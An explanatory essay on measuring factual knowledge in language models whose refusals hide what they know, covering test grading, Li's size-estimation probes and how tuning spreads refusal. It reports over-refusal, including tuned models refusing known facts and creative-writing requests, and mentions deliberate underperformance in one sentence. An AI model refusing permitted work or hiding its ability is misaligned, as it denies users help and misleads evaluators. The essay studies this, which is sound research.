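# Estimating what a language model knows when it refuses questions it could answer

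## What a factual test measures and what a refusal hides

A factual test of a language model is a list of short questions, called items, each with one fixed correct answer. Researchers use these tests to estimate how much a model knows, and some infer from that roughly how large the model is, which many developers keep secret. Both estimates start from the number of correct answers. But many current models decline to answer some items, and a declined item adds nothing to that number even if the model could have answered it correctly.

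If a model answers 40 of 100 test items correctly and refuses the other 60, its accuracy is 40%, because accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all items, including refused ones. Lucky guesses aside, the model knows at least 40 of the facts and may know all 100. It could get this score without any wrong answers by knowing exactly 40 of the facts and refusing only the questions it can't answer, or by knowing nearly all of them and refusing whenever the subject is obscure.

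### Parameters, training and access

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program writes a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The numbers used in this computation are called parameters, or weights. A model has no separate database of facts, so whatever it states without a search tool has to come from its parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

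Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model that gives "Oslo" a high probability after "the capital of Norway is" predicts such text better, so the parameters come to encode facts as a by-product of prediction. The resulting model continues documents, and later tuning makes it behave like an assistant. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the usual order, in which developers train the model first on example instructions with good replies, then on human preferences between replies. This tuning shapes how the model answers, including when it refuses.

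A model can miss a question on a factual test because the fact was never stored in its parameters or because the fact is stored but the model fails to recall it. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) does, and suggests a larger model or more training text for the first problem and later tuning for the second.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model, count its parameters and examine its internal computations. With a closed model, the parameters stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders send text and get text back. Those replies are nearly all the evidence an outside tester has.

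### What counts as a fact

In research on *knowledge capacity*, a fact is usually written as an entity, an attribute and a value. *Physics of Language Models* gives the example (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Li uses the same form but also requires that nobody can derive the value from other known facts or from regularities in language.

One of Li's items asks what year the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, was founded. The answer is 1810. Reasoning can narrow the range, since a town of this kind is unlikely to date from the year 900, but it can't identify the exact year. Li puts the plausible range at about 1500 to 2025, which leaves some 500 possibilities. Picking one of them takes about nine bits, or nine yes-or-no choices, since 2⁹ = 512. Those nine bits must already be in the model's parameters. A question asking for the year ten years before a famous battle would be a poorer test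 because it also requires arithmetic, and Li removes such items.

Some values are much easier to guess than a year. Computer science has a limited number of subfields, so a model may guess a researcher's subfield correctly even if it was never trained on text containing the researcher's name. Li's items about researchers therefore also require the model to name a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person.

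### Correct, wrong and refused

In most recent tests, a second language model follows written instructions to compare each reply with the correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and many later tests have copied these grades. In plainer words, they are correct, wrong and refused, where a refusal is any reply that gives no answer, whatever the reason.

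Graders need rules for which replies get the third grade, "not attempted". Under the grading instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a reply that names Malia and Sasha as Barack Obama's children but adds that the model is not sure counts as correct, because it settles on one answer. A reply that offers several candidates without choosing counts as not attempted. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) gives the same grade to admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives an empty reply the same mark as "I don't know", but counts even a random guess as an attempt. The third grade therefore doesn't distinguish between the reasons an answer is missing.

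A tester can also drop the refused items and divide correct answers by attempted ones. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this measure as "correct given attempted". On the 100-item test, it is 40 out of 40, or 100%. This is no better as an estimate of what the model knows, because the model's own refusals determined which 40 items were counted.

### Four cases behind three grades

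For the purpose of a test, Pan and colleagues define knowing a fact as being able to give the correct answer. A model may or may not know the fact, and it may answer or refuse, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the fact | Correct | Refused and known |
| It does not know the fact | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Refused and unknown |

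For the questions the model answers (left column), the grades roughly show whether it knows the answer. Refused questions (right column) get the same grade whether or not the model knows the answer. If K is the number of refused items the model knows and U is the number it doesn't, the 100-item test gives only K + U = 60, which isn't enough to determine K or U. Pan and colleagues attribute this problem to each run producing only one output per item, so when the model refuses, the answer it would otherwise have given never appears. To elicit those answers, they run the refused items again with an instruction to answer everything.

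The refusal rate also doesn't measure how well a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. A tester can raise the rate just by telling the model to be careful, without improving that ability. Refusing a question the model knows the answer to is called over-refusal, and answering one it doesn't know is called overconfidence.

Cheng and colleagues could fill in all four cases because they decided beforehand which questions to count as known. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that hardly ever refused before tuning, each trivia question ten times, and labelled a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. They then tuned the model to give a set refusal sentence for the unknown questions and tested it on 11,313 questions not used in tuning. It answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly. It refused the remaining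 questions, with 46.19% of the total labelled unknown and 19.24% labelled known.

An outsider with only the graded replies would have seen a single refusal rate, 65.43%, and not that about 29% of those refusals concerned facts the model knew. A tester could not use that share to correct other scores, because it varies. In the same set of experiments, it was about 32% for the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, and about 41% when the researchers tuned the small model on labels that reflected what a different model knew.

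Whether a question counts as known also depends on the labelling rule. The ten-out-of-ten rule labelled 45.05% of the questions as known to the small model, but the model's correct answers and its refusals of known questions add up to 47.81%, so it must have correctly answered some questions that the rule labelled unknown. A looser rule, applied to the same replies, could only move refusals from unknown to known. These models are small and old, so the percentages are little guide to current ones, but the experiment is useful because all four cases are visible in it.

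Outsiders usually cannot repeat this procedure on a closed model because the version from before the refusal training is not available to them. Li compares refusing models with earlier models from the same company that did answer, and concludes that whether a refusing model still knows the facts is "not directly measurable". The earlier model's answers make it plausible that the refusing model still knows them, but do not prove it.

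### Why an answer may be missing

At least six different things can leave an item without an answer.

- Real ignorance: the founding year of a small town is not in the parameters, and the model replies that it does not know.
- Caution about an uncertain answer: the model would have written 1810, which is right, but replies that it cannot confirm the year.
- A safety refusal, in which the model treats the request as harmful or improper: an item asks when chemists first made a certain nerve agent, and the model declines to discuss chemical weapons.
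- Reluctance to discuss a private person: an item asks for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, and the model replies that it does not give out details about individuals.
- A filter outside the model: a separate program finds the name of a pathogen in the question and sends back a stock message before the model has written anything.
- A technical failure: the connection breaks off, and the grader receives an empty reply.

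A missing answer means that the parameters lack the fact only if the cause is real ignorance. If a filter or a broken connection blocked the answer, its absence is no evidence of what the model knows.

The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. An abstention is a refusal in which the model says that it does not know or is not sure, whatever the cause. A model that claims to have no information about a researcher may lack the fact, have learned it only weakly, or have been tuned to avoid discussing private people. This matters particularly for Li's test, because 345 of its 1,400 items ask about named computer scientists and invite the model to say so if it does not know the person. On those items, the same grade covers both "I don't know" and a plain refusal to discuss someone.

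With open-weight models, researchers can examine a model's internal states as well as the wording of its refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared these states when a model refused for lack of knowledge and when it refused on safety grounds, using matched sets of prompts and controlled training to keep differences in subject matter from driving the result. Both kinds of refusal shared one dominant direction, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies refusing. Signals specific to one kind became clear only in the last layers of the computation. Patterns taken from safety refusals also carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. Because the two kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism, a tester who finds an internal sign of refusal still has to determine whether the model refused for lack of knowledge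 or on safety grounds.

### Withheld and hidden knowledge

Even a model that answered every item would not show everything stored in its parameters. Suppose that the model in the 100-item test would get 20 of its 60 refused items right if it had to answer. Those 20 facts are withheld knowledge, which means facts that a model would state correctly if it did not refuse. Suppose also that the parameters store another 10 of the facts, but the model cannot recall them from the questions, so its forced answers would be wrong. Hidden knowledge means all stored facts that do not appear in a model's answers, whether because of refusal or failed recall, so this model has 30 hidden facts. The remaining 30 facts are not stored. The model has an accuracy of 40%, could answer 60 items correctly and stores 70 facts.

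Failed recall is common even where refusals are rare. Calderon and colleagues mention models that can name the club where Oasis played its first gig but cannot name the band that played its first gig there. To measure such failures, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. They counted a fact as stored if the model then gave the answer most of the time, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer each of four separate questions about it most of the time without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, yet the frontier models failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without first writing out any reasoning.

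Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. Refusals explain very little of the gap, since replies that the graders could not mark as right or wrong, including refusals, made up less than 5% of the total. The high storage figures may not hold for more obscure material, because the facts come from Wikipedia. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, such as a founding year, that it could not work out from scratch.

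*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the term hidden knowledge more narrowly, for cases where a model's internal states rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than the probabilities it gives those answers. In three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal ranking was better by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the internal ranking put the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Instructing the model to stop refusing would not recover those answers, but a hint sometimes might. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for this by supplying the first token of the answer and letting the model produce the rest. Deliberate underperformance differs from both withheld and hidden knowledge because the model conceals its ability by giving wrong answers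 rather than openly refusing.

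## From correct answers to stored knowledge and model size

Each fact a model stores takes up space in its parameters, so the number of stored facts sets a minimum size. The founding year of Eliot takes about nine bits. A model that has learned the founding years of a million towns, none of them derivable from the others, must hold at least nine million bits. If a parameter can hold no more than two bits, that model needs at least 4.5 million parameters. For F facts of b bits each, and at most c bits per parameter, the number of parameters N must satisfy

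N ≥ F × b / c.

The value of c comes from experiments on small models and artificial data.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

*Physics of Language Models* trained models of many sizes from scratch, using only short English biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a name drawn at random from 160 million possibilities, along with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The biographies varied in their sentences and sentence order.

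Because the attributes were random, the researchers could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), which takes about 16 bits to specify. The five random attributes and the pronoun together take about 48 bits per person. The biographies also name the city where each person works, but this adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. For each trained model, the researchers computed the fewest bits it must store to reproduce the attributes as accurately as it did, then divided this by its parameter count.

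The result was about two bits per parameter, and it hardly changed with the model's depth, width or total size. The models stored this much only after each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. After 100 appearances, they stored about one bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

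Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They increased the amount of training data until the total amount memorised stopped growing, then divided that maximum by the number of parameters. Their figure counts bits of raw text, while the two-bit figure counts facts about people. The choice between them changes the minimum model size by less than a factor of two.

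Developers train real models on far messier text. In the biography experiments, a model that saw each fact 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge when its training text contained seven parts junk for every useful part. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the junk reduced stored knowledge by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a domain name marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Two models of equal size can therefore store quite different numbers of facts, depending on how often their training text repeated the facts and what else it contained.

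The capacity formula gives a minimum model size that is too low to be useful when applied directly to a short test. The answers to 1,400 items, at nine bits each, total 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters. The test is informative only because its items are a sample from a far larger stock of facts. A model that knows many obscure items in the sample has probably learned many equally obscure facts outside it. To estimate the model's size from its share of correct answers, a tester has to compare that share with the shares for models of known size.

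### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

A few concepts appear very often in text, and most appear rarely. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, where α is a constant slightly above 1. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) puts α at 1.23 for 65,026 scholarly concepts. With that value, the tenth most common concept appears about a seventeenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about one five-thousandth as often.

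A fact must appear some number of times in the training data before a model can recall it, and a larger model needs fewer appearances. Smith and colleagues explain this by interference. A model represents each concept as a direction in an internal space, but there are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Retrieving one concept also picks up a little of all the others, which acts as noise. The typical overlap between two directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so a larger model, which has more dimensions, has less noise. A concept mentioned more often has a stronger signal, and the model recalls it when the signal exceeds the noise.

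Under these assumptions, a model stores roughly the k* most frequent facts, and k* grows as a power of the parameter count, so every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the number of stored facts by the same factor. The effect on accuracy depends on how the tester picks the items.

Suppose a test draws 100 items from each of five bands of facts. The first band holds the 1,000 most common facts, the second holds those ranked from 1,000 to 10,000, and so on up to ten million. A model that knows the top 10,000 facts answers the first two bands correctly and scores 40%. One that knows the top 100,000 scores 60%. Each tenfold increase in known facts adds 20 percentage points, so accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of k*, and therefore with the logarithm of size. If the tester drew the items evenly from all ten million facts, the same two models would score 0.1% and 1%. The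 straight line therefore comes from both the long tail of facts and the equal number of items in each band.

Smith and colleagues tested the effects of size and frequency by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked each reference against bibliographic databases, and the researchers scored it between 0 and 1 by how much of it was real and relevant. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

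quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle. For a topic with 10,000 works, this gives a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. Ten times as many works on a topic have about the same effect as twice as many parameters.

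Size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in quality across all pairs of model and topic, and the number of works for another 18%. When each model's results were averaged over the topics, size accounted for 79%. The larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

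These results fit the interference account but don't establish it. The researchers could not test its assumptions separately, and they chose the logistic function for convenience, not because the theory required it. Models of the same size differed in quality by as much as 0.23. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four did the human checks of its accuracy. The experiment is useful for a study of refusals because refusals were so rare, with only one among 912 pairs of model and topic.

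### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's test applies the same relation to models of unknown size. Li published it in April 2026 and later revised the scoring and the items. It has 1,400 items in seven tiers of 200, from T1 (widely known) to T7 (very obscure).

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the items. Of those, 318 ended up in the two easiest tiers even when Li asked for harder ones, because a model cannot write questions about facts it doesn't know. Li wrote 97 more by hand or carried them over from earlier versions. For the obscure tiers, Li used databases, which supplied every item in T5, T6 and T7. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, supplied 557 items about subjects such as universities, journals, museums, bridges and towns. The other 345 items are about computer scientists and come from two bibliographic databases, DBLP and OpenAlex.

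One item each from an easy, a middle and a hard tier shows the range:

- T1: Who designed the Sydney Opera House? (Jørn Utzon)
- T4: In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? (1980)
- T7: Into what body of water does the Bolshaya Khopa in Arkhangelsk Oblast, Russia, flow? (The Soyana)

Li put every candidate question to six reference models and assigned it to the tier of the smallest model that answered correctly. Questions that none of them could answer went into T7. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, which often means that the question is ambiguous.

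| Tier | Reference model that must answer | Parameters | Rise in tier accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| T2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| T3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| T4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| T5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| T6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 points |
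| T7 | none | – | 2.2 points |

A tier therefore reflects how hard an item was for these six models, which isn't always how hard people would find it. For example, the year of the Battle of Hastings is in T3. The method also inflates the reference models' scores, since an item can be in T6 only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model from Google, got it right. For this reason, Li gives no size estimate for Gemini models in the main results.

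Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades the replies. It marks most replies correct, wrong or refused. For the computer scientists, it also has a file on each person that lists affiliations, co-authors, papers and named systems. A reply earns a full point if it names the right subfield and something that matches the file, and half a point if it gives only the subfield. Li checked a sample of the grades by hand and estimates that the grader misgrades 0.1–0.2% of replies.

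The revised version scores both wrong answers and refusals as 0, dropping Li's original penalty for wrong answers. AIMS's *IKP*, a Stanford lab's page on the test, likewise gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, refusals included. Li removed 89 items after an automated check for shared names and ambiguous labels, leaving 1,311. A model's accuracy is the unweighted average of its seven tier scores. This is usually a point or two below the share of all items answered correctly, because the check removed more items from the harder tiers.

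### The calibration curve

Li then ran the test on open-weight models and fitted a straight line to the results of 93 of them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The line is

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where A is accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The last column of the table above shows where those points come from, since the average of the seven tier slopes is also 15.9. T1 distinguishes only among very small models, because larger ones get nearly everything right, and T7 barely distinguishes among the open-weight models at all. The tiers between them rise one after another as models grow, and averaging these staggered rises produces something close to a straight line. A test with a different mix of tiers would give a different slope, and possibly a bend.

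The line has an R² of 0.910, which means that it accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% with thinking mode off, so it did not write out reasoning before answering. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.735 leaves 0.493, and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.10. Ten to the power of 3.10 is about 1,260, so the estimate is 1,260 billion parameters, or about 1.3 trillion.

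Li calls this number the model's effective knowledge capacity, meaning the size at which an open-weight model would be expected to get the same score. It equals the true parameter count only if the closed model stores and outputs facts about as well as a typical open-weight model of its size.

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes a model's estimated size by about 16%, and a difference of 4.8 points doubles or halves it. On a test of 1,311 items, 4.8 points is about 63 items. A model's estimated size therefore falls by half if it refuses 63 items that it would otherwise have answered correctly, spread evenly over the tiers.

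The curve also pools models released over almost three years, from September 2023 to June 2026. If developers had learned to fit more facts into the same number of parameters, a curve based partly on older models would overestimate the size of the newest ones. Li checked for this by adding the release date to the fit for 100 open-weight models. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no change. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent re-analysis of the first version of Li's paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, also found no clear trend after adjusting for developer and model family. A slow rise remains possible. At the upper end of Li's interval, accuracy would rise by four points a year, enough to inflate the size estimate for a model one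 year newer by a factor of about 1.8.

### How far off the estimates are

When model sizes differ by a factor of more than 10,000, a fit can have a high R² and still be far off for individual models. Li measured these errors with leave-one-out cross-validation, removing one of the 93 models, fitting the line to the other 92, estimating the removed model's size from its accuracy, and repeating this for every model. The median error was a factor of 1.48, which for a model with 100 billion parameters would mean an estimate of either 148 or 68 billion. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

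The largest errors were much bigger. The estimate for Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia tuned heavily after pretraining, was about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size. The estimate for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, was about 18 billion. Li suspects that Scout's training made it refuse many items.

Given this scatter, the 90% prediction interval for a new model's size extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, it runs from about 0.4 to 4.0 trillion parameters. For models that resemble the calibration models, the interval should contain the true size nine times out of ten. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to only eight percentage points of accuracy above or below the line.

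It is harder to establish whether a closed model resembles the open-weight models used to fit the line. Before fitting it, Li excluded open-weight models that refused extremely often and some whose later training had made their answers worse. This made the curve cleaner, but the interval now mostly reflects errors for models that answer when they can. A closed model that refuses hundreds of items can fall well outside it. There are also hardly any open-weight models to fit the line to above about 1 trillion parameters, where Li estimates several of the best-known closed models to be.

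The test's history is another reason for caution. Its first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reduced this to about 1.5 trillion by changing one scoring rule and removing faulty items, but they did not consider their own figure reliable either. Li replied that the test, in its form at the time, "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version estimates 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC still considered the basic idea sound, and accuracy has tracked size among open-weight models in both versions. The weakness is in using that relation to estimate the size of a closed model.

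### Total and active parameters

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small routing component selects a few experts to do the computation. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the two counts are the same.

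A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes that could go into the calibration curve, total parameters and active parameters, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more. For 41 open-weight models of this kind, Li found that total parameters predicted accuracy better, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 for active parameters. The capacity argument leads us to expect this, because different experts can hold different facts, and those facts take up parameters even when the experts are idle. For example, a question about a Russian river may activate experts that a question about a bridge does not.

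The R² values of 0.67 and 0.41 differ partly because developers vary total size more than active size. A predictor with a narrower range gives a lower R² even if the underlying relation is just as strong. In a straight-line fit, R² equals the squared slope times the variance of the predictor, divided by the variance of the outcome. Both of Li's fits use the same 41 accuracies, and their slopes are almost identical (0.145 and 0.144), so the difference in R² implies that active sizes are spread only about 79% as widely as total sizes on the logarithmic scale.

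The lower figure would probably rise if the models covered a wider range of active sizes. But the narrow range cannot explain why total parameters predict knowledge better on the same 41 models. If knowledge depended only on active parameters, total parameters would predict it only because the two tend to grow together, so they should predict it less well. With 41 models from a limited number of developers, chance and differences in training data could still account for some of the gap.

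Controlled experiments give more direct evidence that knowledge capacity depends on total parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet dense models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. If capacity depended on active parameters alone, the difference would have been about elevenfold. Smith and colleagues also found that total size gave a reasonable straight-line fit (R² 0.71) when they added mixture-of-experts models to their dense ones.

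Sources differ on whether a mixture-of-experts model stores slightly more or slightly less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size. The mixture-of-experts model scores two to four points higher in Li's data, but does worse in Smith and colleagues' data and in the biography experiments. Li fits a single line to both kinds of model, because a line fitted only to mixture-of-experts models did not recover their known sizes any better. Using the mixture-of-experts line for closed models would raise the highest estimates by about 18%, which is small compared with a factor of 3.2.

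### Estimating size from famous texts

Another way to infer size from replies alone is to test models on text that nearly all of them have seen many times. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 37 widely copied works, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the U.S. Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models guess correctly more often. Differences in training data should matter less here than in Li's test, because almost any large collection of web text contains many copies of a famous work like *Alice in Wonderland*, whereas coverage of Li's obscure items depends on what each developer happened to include.

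Nikolić took 100 fragments from every work at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. Four recent, little-known texts served as a baseline to separate memorisation from a general ability to predict English. This gave 444 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić reduced these to a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of figures on which the models differ most. Nikolić then fitted a curve in which model size grows exponentially with that score.

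For 19 dense open-weight models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fit had an R² of 0.95. In leave-one-out validation, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. In Li's test, the estimates were that close for only 72% of models, but its models covered a much wider range of sizes and included mixture-of-experts models, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The method is much less precise for mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić claims only a lower bound for them, which is either half the size that the curve gives or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms, whichever is larger. The bound held for all 16 open-weight models in the test, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and there was no way to tell in advance which models would get a low bound. Predicting a famous text may depend more on the active parameters than recalling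 a rare fact does, which would explain why this method falls short on these models and Li's does not. Nikolić treats every closed model as a possible mixture of experts, and so gives only lower bounds for those too.

The two researchers' results can be compared for the closed models they both tested. The ranges for the three Claude models come from applying Li's curve to their accuracy without thinking mode.

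| Model | Estimate from Li's curve | 90% prediction interval | Lower bound from Nikolić |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.68–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.33–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 0.4–4.0 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 9–88 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 15–157 billion | 405 billion |

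The two methods are compatible for the first three models, since each lower bound is below Li's estimate. For the two GPT models, this agreement is weak support, because a bound of 111 billion parameters excludes only sizes below Li's interval. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the bound is above Li's estimate but within the interval. The two methods conflict for Claude Sonnet 4, whose 51.1% accuracy on Li's test corresponds to 49 billion parameters, yet it predicted famous texts better than dense models with 405 billion parameters.

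Nobody outside Anthropic can check either figure, and unusually heavy training on literature could also produce a high score on famous texts. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the items in tier T5 of Li's test, which counts a refusal the same as not knowing. A model has much less reason to refuse when asked for the next word of a passage. Li's curve most likely makes Sonnet 4 look several times smaller than it is, because so much of what the model knows never appeared in its answers.

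## Why trained models refuse questions they can answer

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of a set of trivia questions. A model that has only learned to predict text completes "The town of Eliot was founded in" with a year, right or wrong. Refusals come mainly from the tuning that follows pretraining, when developers train models to say when they don't know an answer, so that they invent fewer facts, and to decline harmful requests. Either kind of tuning can make a model refuse a harmless question that it could have answered.

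### When refusing scores better than answering

Models invent facts after pretraining because many facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later tuning could turn those errors into abstentions, but most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention.

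Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never says anything false, while Model B guesses. Some of B's guesses are right, so B scores higher, and a developer who tunes for test scores ends up with B. To get a model like A, the developer has to penalize wrong answers. A talk on the paper, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative number for a wrong answer.

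That negative number is the penalty λ, and it determines how confident a model must be before answering pays. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is p + (1 − p)λ, and refusing always scores 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

p > |λ| / (1 + |λ|).

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The required confidence is 50% at λ = −1, 75% at λ = −3 and 90% at λ = −9.

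A model tuned to this rule withholds correct answers even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose λ = −3 and the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 items. If it answers them all, it can expect to gain 70 points for correct answers and lose 90 for wrong ones, a net loss of 20. Refusing all 100 is therefore better, although about 70 of the answers would have been right. A test that counts only correct answers would record those facts as missing.

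A model also refuses questions it can answer when it underestimates its own accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time on some type of question but its internal estimate is only 60%, it refuses those questions too. Answering 100 of them would have earned 60 points after the penalty, so in this case refusing lowers the model's score on the developer's own measure. Underconfidence is most likely to matter for obscure facts, which a model may recall correctly but weakly.

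Developers often don't disclose how they train models to refuse, but the replies to Li's test suggest that practice varies widely. For the three most obscure tiers, Li calculated what share of the replies that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than refusals. The share was 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of the next generation, GPT-5. It averaged 11% for Claude models and was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, also reports far fewer invented facts from GPT-5.

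### How abstention spreads to known facts

Developers want a model to refuse only when it doesn't know the answer, but a tuning example shows just a question and a refusal. The model may learn a broader rule, such as refusing whenever a name is unfamiliar. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, about 29% of the tuned model's refusals concerned facts it knew.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited the answers in the tuning data to remove facts the model never learned in pretraining, instead of only adding refusals. Their premise was that ordinary tuning examples often contain such facts. Learning to imitate these answers rewards the model for stating things it doesn't know.

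Researchers tuning Qwen3-4B split each example answer into separate claims. A helper model wrote five questions about each claim, and Qwen3-4B answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The helper model then rewrote the example without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

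They tested the results on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The unanswerable questions rest on false premises (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC) or have nouns replaced with made-up ones (RefuNQ). The published precision and recall imply these refusal rates:

| Test | Tuning data | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
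| FalseQA | Ordinary | 57% | 12% |
| FalseQA | Matched to the model's knowledge | 64% | 23% |
| NEC | Ordinary | 44% | 12% |
| NEC | Matched to the model's knowledge | 66% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Ordinary | 51% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Matched to the model's knowledge | 79% | 47% |

The matched data increased correct refusals on every test, but also roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because a model with 4 billion parameters doesn't know the answer to every answerable question.

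A test on biographies gives better evidence of how many facts are lost to refusals. When asked to describe 500 people, the model with ordinary tuning refused 4 times and the matched version refused 252 times. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the added refusals were for people the ordinary model had invented details about. But the total number of true claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. A refusal removes a biography's true claims along with its false ones, and about a third of the claims in the ordinary model's biographies were true.

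The matched version also refused some requests that have little to do with facts. On an instruction-following test of 541 prompts, it refused 30, mostly creative-writing tasks.

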